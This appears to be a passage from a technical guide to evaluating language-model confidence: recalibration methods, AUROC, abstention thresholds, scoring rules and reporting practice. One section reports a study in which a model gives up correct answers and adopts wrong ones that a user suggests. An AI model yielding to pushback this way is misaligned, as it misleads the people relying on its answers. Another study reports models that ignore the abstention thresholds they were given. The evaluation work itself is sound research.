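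### Three ways to recalibrate

When a channel ranks answers well, an evaluator can correct its confidence values with a mapping fitted on labelled answers. Three mappings are common. The first two use the log-odds of the confidence, *z* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is positive when *c* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

- Temperature scaling divides *z* by a single number τ, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5.
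- Platt scaling replaces *z* with *az* + *d*, so it can shift all the scores as well as stretch or compress them.
- Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function, as described for the Brier score.

The usual way to choose τ, or *a* and *d*, is to minimize the log loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the recalibrated probability of the actual outcome (the answer being right or wrong). The table shows each mapping fitted to T's 20 answers.

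| Mapping | 0.99 becomes | 0.95 becomes | 0.85 becomes | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| Temperature (τ = 4.2) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.181 | 0.215 |
| Platt | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.062 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.152 |

T's AUROC is 0.823 in every row because all three mappings keep the groups in the same order. But temperature scaling corrects only part of the miscalibration. Dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign, so a score of 0.85 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, although only one in six answers with that score is right. Platt scaling also adds an offset, so it can move the score below 0.5.

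A single temperature may also not be enough to calibrate a real model. In Tian and colleagues' tests, it reduced the ECE of GPT-4's sampling agreement on TruthfulQA only from 0.445 to 0.334. In other cases it made ECE slightly worse, such as for GPT-4's stated confidence on TriviaQA, where ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.038. This can happen because the fit minimizes log loss, not ECE.

The more flexible mappings look better in the table partly because they were fitted and tested on the same answers. With few labelled answers, isotonic regression can fit chance variation in small groups, while temperature scaling is much less prone to this because it fits only one parameter. The choice of mapping therefore depends on how much labelled data there is, and checking it requires held-out answers.

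### When temperature scaling reorders questions

The claim that temperature scaling cannot affect AUROC holds for T, where it acts on one score per answer. It can fail with three or more options, when the temperature acts on the model's raw scores (logits) and the evaluator then takes the top option's probability as the confidence. That probability is

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}},$$

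where *g*ⱼ is the gap between the logit of the top option and that of option *j*, and the sum covers all the other options. Consider two questions with four options each.

| Question | Logits | Top probability at τ = 1 | Top probability at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1.9, −10, −10 | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.475 | 0.948 |

At a temperature of 1 the model is more confident about question 1, but at 0.25 it is far more confident about question 2. In question 1, the top option's logit is only 0.1 above that of its single rival, so lowering the temperature barely separates the two. In question 2, the top option's logit is 1 above that of each of its three rivals. Those rivals together hold more than half of the probability at first, but they lose almost all of it as the temperature falls. The model becomes more confident about question 2 than question 1 once the temperature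 drops below about 0.82.

If the model had answered question 1 correctly and question 2 incorrectly, this pair would have changed from a win to a loss in the AUROC calculation. Overconfident models usually need a temperature above 1, which can also reverse the order of the two questions. If the logits were four times as large, the top probabilities would start at 0.599 and 0.948, and a temperature of 4 would bring them to 0.525 and 0.475.

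With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, so a positive temperature can't change how items rank by confidence. With more options the ranking can change, but an evaluator can preserve it by taking the top probability first and recalibrating that with any strictly increasing function. An evaluator who applies the temperature to the option logits instead has to recompute AUROC, which may rise or fall.

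Plaut and colleagues tested both the top option's probability and its logit alone. The logit ignores the other options, so comparing the two shows how much those options contribute to a ranking. In the 14-model version, the probability had the higher AUROC in ten of the 12 models with available logits. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.817 for the probability and 0.726 for the logit. SOLAR was an exception, with 0.599 for the probability and 0.652 for the logit.

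### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

A developer who only needs to decide whether the model should answer or abstain can leave the scores as they are and use labelled answers to choose a threshold. For T, any threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 keeps the best group, even if the developer doesn't know that answers scored 0.99 are correct only 87.5% of the time.

Plaut and colleagues tested how few labels this takes. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost one point in one version of the test and two in the other. For each model they drew 20 labelled questions at random, found the threshold that scored best on those 20, and applied it to the remaining questions. The table shows points per 100 questions for six of the 14 models when a wrong answer lost two points.

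| Model | Answering everything | Threshold from 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The largest improvements are the least impressive because they come mostly from abstaining. A system that abstains on every question scores zero. Falcon 7B gains 110 points by answering almost nothing, but it still scores below zero. The same is true of five of the 14 models, all with an AUROC below 0.64. GPT-3.5 Turbo gains fewer points but benefits much more, because its token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to raise its score from near zero to 27.

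When the penalty for a wrong answer was only one point, the most accurate models gained almost nothing. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 73.3 to 73.6, and Llama 3 70B's did not change. Twenty questions worked almost as well as half of the data set, but ten worked much worse.

A better average score is not a limit on the error rate, however. If all 20 labelled answers passed the threshold and were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose 2017 work on selective classification Tian and colleagues cite for their AUC measure, developed a method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It works roughly as follows:

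1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate *r* among the answers given, and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the labelled answers that pass, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*.
3. Find the error rate *b* at which *e* or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

4. If *b* is at most *r*, the threshold is acceptable, and a lower one may allow the system to answer more questions. If not, try a higher one.

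Each extra threshold the method tries is another chance for one to pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. A binary search tries only about ten for 1,000 labelled answers. The true error rate of the chosen threshold is then no higher than *r*, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample.

The guarantee requires far more labels than Plaut and colleagues' test does. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence at one threshold fixed in advance, we need 59 answers that pass the threshold with no errors, or 200 with at most four errors. If we try ten thresholds, we need 104 error-free answers instead of 59. T's best group has one error in eight answers, which guarantees only an error rate below 47%.

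The guarantee holds even if the channel is miscalibrated or ranks answers poorly. With a poor ranking, the method finds either no acceptable threshold or one that accepts few answers. The guarantee requires the new questions to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

### Moving to harder questions

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and several other models that return a probability for each listed option. One test used 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and in English. The other used 52 written case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. The table shows results for three of the models on the case descriptions.

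| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40.4% | 0.730 | 0.331 | 0.811 (0.679–0.922) |
| Clef | 59.6% | 0.624 | 0.066 | 0.800 (0.668–0.899) |
| Jev | 50.0% | 0.659 | 0.174 | 0.737 (0.598–0.859) |

Microsoft-Decision-1 is a real counterpart to T. Its ECE is five times Clef's, but the two models rank their own answers about equally well. Recalibration could remove much of that difference in ECE, although it wouldn't make Microsoft-Decision-1's diagnoses more accurate. Because the cases have different numbers of options, applying a temperature to the option probabilities could change how the cases rank by confidence, so it would be safer to remap only the top probability.

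Jev's results suggest that a threshold can become less reliable when the questions change. On the English examination questions, its ECE was 0.010 and its AUROC 0.916. It gave 132 of its 172 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 98.5% of those were right. On the case descriptions, 13 answers met the same threshold, and two of them were wrong. Thirteen answers are too few to measure the new error rate precisely, but ECE and AUROC both got worse too. Recalibrating Jev on case descriptions would correct its probabilities but could not make it rank answers as well as it did on the examination questions.

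In another 18 cases, none of the listed diagnoses was right. Six of the nine model configurations in the study still gave at least one of these wrong answers a probability of 0.90 or more. The option probabilities add up to 1 whether or not the right diagnosis is on the list, so a mapping fitted only on questions with a right option can't account for such errors.

GPT-6 Sol made only one error on the 172 examination questions in each language. Any AUROC would have depended on where that single answer fell in the ranking, so Madrid-García and colleagues did not report one. Even that error is doubtful, because the question was about preventing hip fractures and dated from 2011–2012, and they suggest that the official answer may be out of date. On the case descriptions, GPT-6 Sol made 12 errors, enough to calculate an AUROC of 0.872, with an interval from 0.749 to 0.957. Harder questions make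 it possible to measure how well a very accurate model ranks its answers, but Jev's results show that this may differ from how well it ranks them on easier questions.

### When a conversation changes the ranking

A channel's ranking can also change within a single conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions from TriviaQA, then had the user object to each answer and suggest a plausible wrong one. When the model answered again, its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Tran measured four channels before and after the objection on the same 195 questions, including P(True), the model's own rating of its answer, and a probe trained on the model's internal state at the first answers.

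| Channel | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Token confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |

Before the objection, token confidence ranks answers well, while stated confidence ranks them barely better than chance. Afterwards, stated confidence ranks them better than token confidence does. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.04 for these AUROCs, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either change.

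No increasing function can bring token confidence back from 0.630 to 0.852, so a mapping fitted on first answers would fail here even if it worked well on those answers. Kim and Kang's swapped mappings also failed when the text before the answer changed. In Tran's experiment, part of the explanation may be that the user's message contains the wrong answer. A model that accepts that answer can copy it, and copied text tends to have a high probability whether or not it is true.

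The fall in the ECE of stated confidence is also misleading. Average stated confidence dropped from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy dropped from 0.59 to 0.44, so the model was about as underconfident after the objection as before it.

P(True) kept its ranking, so it is the best candidate for this kind of conversation. But the comparison covers one model, one data set and one kind of objection, and Tran presents it as exploratory. In four other models, the channels also changed differently from one another, but not in the same pattern as in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who wants to use confidence throughout a conversation should therefore also collect labelled answers from later turns and use them to choose both the channel and the mapping.

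### A channel with only two scores

Even when the ranking is stable and the scale is easy to correct, a channel may offer too few thresholds. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to state more informative confidence. Before training, it gave almost every answer near-maximum confidence, and its AUROC on 1,000 TriviaQA questions was 0.554. For the training data, Cacioli drew ten responses to each of 2,000 other questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (Counting right responses takes reference answers, so the target is a success rate and not sampling agreement alone.)

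The first version kept only questions on which the most common response was right. Nearly all the targets were then high, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Cacioli had preregistered this version and reports it as a negative result. A second version, devised afterwards, used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on the match between questions and targets.

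The trained model stated 95% confidence for 498 of the 1,000 answers and 5% for 494. In the first group 77.1% of the answers were right, compared with 22.3% in the second. About 78% of all the right answers and 23% of all the wrong ones received the high score. For a channel with two scores, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares, which gives the model's AUROC of 0.774.

Both scores are too extreme, with an ECE of roughly 0.17, but they are easy to recalibrate by changing 95% to about 77% and 5% to about 22%. The harder problem is that the developer has only one useful threshold, so the system can answer either about half the questions with a 23% error rate or all of them with a 50% error rate. If the application allows only 10% errors, no threshold on this score can meet that limit, even after recalibration. A second channel that separates the tied answers might make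 it possible.

The training also lowered the model's accuracy on the same questions from 57.2% to 49.7%, a drop that AUROC doesn't show. The model became better at recognizing wrong answers, but giving more of them offset part of that gain. Cacioli treats the second version as exploratory until someone replicates it.

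## Deciding which measure settles the comparison

Whether V or T is the better channel depends on what someone will do with its scores. A developer who can tune a threshold on labelled answers needs different properties in a score than a reader who sees "85% sure" next to an answer. The table lists five common uses and the measure that should settle the comparison for each.

| Use of the score | What it requires | Measure that decides |
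|---|---|---|
| Abstention, threshold tuned on labelled data | A good ranking around the threshold | Payoff or selective risk on held-out answers |
| Abstention, threshold fixed in advance | A good ranking, and correct values near the threshold | Payoff at that threshold |
| A number shown to a person | A good ranking, and correct values everywhere | Brier score, with its reliability and resolution terms |
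| A forecast of average accuracy | A correct average | Accuracy minus average confidence |
| A ranking for human review | A good ranking | Share of errors caught for a given amount of review |

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero when

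$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, the system should answer when *p* is above 0.5. If it loses four, the threshold is 0.8. The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

The table applies the rule to the 20 answers. Recalibrated T uses each group's accuracy on these same answers as its confidence, so its results are optimistic.

| Channel | Answered, *c* = 1 | Payoff, *c* = 1 | Answered, *c* = 4 | Payoff, *c* = 4 |
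|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| T, raw | 20 | 4 | 20 | −20 |
| T, recalibrated | 14 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Constant 0.6 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect ranking, calibrated | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Discrimination limits the score that any threshold can achieve. When *c* is 4, answering the questions in V's better group would lose five points, because seven answers are right and three are wrong, so the best option with V is to abstain. T's top group has seven right answers and one wrong, which gives 7 − 4 = 3 points. Recalibration cannot raise either limit without changing how the channel groups the answers.

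Calibration determines whether the formula's threshold reaches that limit. Raw T falls short because all its scores are above 0.8. A developer with labelled answers could instead set the threshold at 0.97 and gain the three points without changing the scores.

The choice between V and T therefore depends on how the developer sets the threshold. With the best threshold for each channel, T earns more than V for every *c* between 0.2 and 7, and the same outside that range. With the threshold from the formula, raw T earns no more than V at any *c*, and V beats the constant only when *c* is between 1 and about 2.3.

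Comparing T and V by AUROC identifies the right channel for a tuned threshold because T's limit is never below V's. AUROC doesn't distinguish channels A and B, which both score 0.875. With tuned thresholds, A earns more when *c* is below 3 and B earns more when it is above 3, because A's most confident answer is wrong. A developer who knows the penalty for an error should compare payoffs at that penalty.

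### Thresholds on real data

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested the rule on support tickets that a system could send to one of eight queues or leave to a person. Gupta assumed a penalty of 0 for choosing the right queue, 1 for leaving the ticket to a person and 5 for choosing the wrong queue. Compared with leaving the ticket to a person, the right queue lowers the penalty by 1 and the wrong queue raises it by 4, so the threshold is again 0.8.

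Four language models, each with and without examples in the prompt, classified 1,000 tickets. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave every ticket a confidence of 1, but only 45.9% of its answers were right. Acting on those scores would have lost about 2.7 points per ticket, compared with 1 for leaving everything to people. Isotonic regression, fitted on 500 other tickets, changed every score to 0.48, which lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.541 to 0.021. With the new scores, the system left every ticket to a person.

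Six of the other seven model and prompt combinations also routed nothing after recalibration. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which lowered the average cost from 1 to 0.981. As with V, calibration prevented a large loss, but the scores did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones well enough to lower the average cost much below 1.

Gupta also trained four ordinary classifiers on 33,486 labelled tickets and tuned their thresholds on separate data. The best thresholds were 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, although the costs implied 0.80 for all four. For the logistic regression, the tuned threshold of 0.60 gave a cost of 0.472, while the fixed threshold of 0.80 gave 0.556. Based on the reported coverage and accuracy, the tuned threshold did better because tickets with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 were classified correctly about 85% of the time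 and so were worth routing.

A developer could also state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests whether models adjust to such penalties, as does Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a required probability of 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, and without it by 5.5 points. A model that followed the rule would never abstain less as the requirement rose. (Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier case study did abstain more, but still scored worse than a model that never answers at 0.75 and 0.9.)

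Applying the threshold outside the model avoids this problem but needs calibrated scores. Moon tried it with P(True) on OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to *c* = 3. With raw scores, the system lost 0.887 points per question. After recalibration on 100 labelled answers, it lost 0.042, and with 200 it gained 0.023. Using all 2,540 labelled answers raised the gain only to 0.036.

The gain stayed so small because P(True) had limited discrimination between right and wrong answers. Across the 12 models, recalibrated P(True) scored about 39% of what perfect selection would have scored at *c* = 1, but only 10% at *c* = 3 and 2% at *c* = 9. When errors are penalized heavily, only groups of answers that are almost all right are worth giving, and P(True) identified few such groups.

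The repair also depended on the questions. When Moon fitted the mapping on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the questions at *c* = 3 and did worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

### Forecasts, human review and numbers shown to people

Forecasting how many answers in a batch are right requires only that the average confidence be correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) defines calibration bias as accuracy minus average confidence. The bias is 0 for V and −0.336 for T. This measure gives no information about individual answers. If a channel gave 0.5 to all 12 right answers and 0.75 to all 8 wrong ones, its average confidence would equal its accuracy of 0.6, even though every wrong answer received more confidence than every right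 one.

Human review instead needs discrimination. The reviewer uses only the order of the confidence values, so T's inflated values make no difference. If a person has time to check six of the 20 answers, checking T's lowest six finds five of the eight errors. Checking six from V's lower group finds three on average, and checking six at random finds 2.4. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports the share of errors caught for review and the share of wrong decisions that escape it. These measures describe this use more directly than AUROC does.

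A person who sees a number may use it for any of these purposes, and the developer doesn't know how much an error would harm that person. T's "85%" would mislead almost anyone, because only one in six of those answers is right. V's numbers are correct, but the reader learns little from them. A measure for this use has to account for many possible levels of harm at once, as the Brier score does.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

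Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, averaged the payoff over all thresholds to get the Behavioral Alignment Score. For a threshold *t*, the matching cost of a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*). A system with confidence *s* answers at every threshold up to *s* and abstains above it. Adding up the payoffs over those thresholds gives

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right,}\\[2pt] s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

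BAS is the average of *U* over all answers. A system that never answers scores 0, and the maximum is 1. At a confidence of 0.5, a right answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one scores −0.19. At 0.99, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62.

If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the stated confidence is *s*, the expected BAS is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope in *s* is (*p* − *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* is below *p* and negative when *s* is above it, so the expected score is always highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Among calibrated channels, those that better separate right answers from wrong ones also score higher.

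The Brier score has a link to answer-or-abstain decisions similar to that of BAS, although Wu and colleagues present this link as something the Brier score lacks. The RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, is the same average over thresholds as BAS, except that each threshold *t* is weighted by 2(1 − *t*) instead of equally. On a fixed set of answers, the two measures therefore differ only in how they weight the possible penalties for a wrong answer. BAS gives 25% of its weight to penalties above 3 and 10% to penalties above 9, while the Brier score gives them about 6% and 1%.

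This difference can reverse a ranking, as the worked examples show. A and B appear here after isotonic recalibration.

| Channel | BAS (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.246 | 0.230 |
| T, raw | −0.068 | 0.322 |
| T, recalibrated | 0.341 | 0.152 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.233 | 0.240 |
| A, recalibrated | 0.472 | 0.046 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.488 | 0.086 |

B scores better than A on BAS but worse on the Brier score, although both channels are calibrated on these answers. Both rankings are right, because A is better when errors do little harm and B is better when they do a lot. A developer who knows roughly how much harm errors will do can weight the thresholds to match.

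Wu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 12 models on medical questions (MedQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so people who relied on the stated confidence on SimpleQA would do worse on average than if they ignored the model. The table shows the SimpleQA results for four of the models.

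| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.585 | 0.77 | −0.66 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |

Mistral Medium and Llama 3.3 are almost equal on every measure except BAS. Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1, which BAS penalizes heavily. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, warns that a single wrong answer with confidence close to 1 can dominate the score.

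The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would make BAS minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues lower confidences of 1 to 0.9999. Each wrong answer given with full confidence then contributes −8.2. With a limit of 0.999 it would contribute −5.9, and with 0.999999 it would contribute −12.8. When models often state 100% confidence, differences in their BAS can therefore depend heavily on this limit.

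Isotonic recalibration raised Llama 3.3's BAS from −2.97 to 0.024, but a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score about 0.020. In all five models that Wu and colleagues recalibrated, BAS ended within 0.01 of the corresponding baseline. (The comparison is approximate because the accuracies come from the main test, not the recalibration test.) Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence, but there was little sign that stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Perfect discrimination would have given Llama 3.3 a BAS of 0.194.

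Wu and colleagues also tried weights that favour high thresholds. GPT-4o's BAS on AIME fell from −5.06 with equal weights to −13.61 with weights proportional to *t*². Changing the weights did not change the order of the three models on any data set, although A and B show that it can.

### Should calibration or discrimination come first?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call for a calibration score with every benchmark result. They found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most benchmarks already provide the labels needed, so reporting calibration would take little extra work. The two researchers propose that leaderboards add a calibration column and that reviewers treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method.

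The best argument for calibration is that some people and programs act on a model's confidence without adjusting it. A patient who reads "95% sure" can't recalibrate the number, and an automated agent may act whenever its confidence passes a fixed value. In such cases miscalibration does harm even if the ranking is excellent, as raw T's loss of 20 points shows.

But some of their examples are about discrimination. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, prefer the one whose errors are flagged, and call the difference calibration. They also describe hedging on every response as a calibration failure. Yona and colleagues showed that a model can be calibrated without flagging any errors, by giving every answer the same confidence. Data filtering, another of their examples, often needs only a ranking.

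The argument for putting discrimination first is that developers can repair calibration more easily. In Moon's test, recalibrating with 200 labelled answers was enough to turn a large loss into a small gain, but no increasing function of the scores can improve how a channel ranks answers. The argument is weaker when labels are scarce or the questions keep changing, because recalibration may then fail, as it did between TriviaQA and PopQA.

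A developer who is choosing a channel and has labelled answers from the intended use should therefore compare discrimination first. They can then recalibrate, and settle any remaining conflict by comparing payoffs on held-out answers. If people will use the model without recalibration, the confidence values themselves matter from the start. Even then, ECE is a poor choice for the leaderboard column, because a constant confidence can get the best score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score doesn't have this weakness. The Brier score depends on accuracy, though, so the column should also show what a constant confidence would score for the same model.

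### What to report

A comparison of confidence channels should include enough for readers with different uses and costs to reach their own decision:

1. The accuracy of the answers and the number of errors, not just the number of questions.
2. AUROC for each channel with an interval, and an interval for the difference between channels on the same answers.
3. A stepwise risk–coverage curve, with the planned threshold marked if there is one.
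4. The reliability and resolution terms of the Brier score, with the method used to group the answers.
5. Results before and after recalibration, with the number and source of the labelled answers. The evaluator should fix the mapping and any threshold before looking at the test answers.
6. The same measures for a constant confidence equal to the accuracy on the calibration answers.
7. The average payoff at the expected cost of an error and at a few costs on either side. Gupta tried 16 combinations of costs, and the tuned policy beat both routing everything and routing nothing in 14 of them.
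8. If the model itself decides when to abstain, how often it does so, whether its decisions follow the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. Moon recommends reporting all three because a model can do well on one and fail another.
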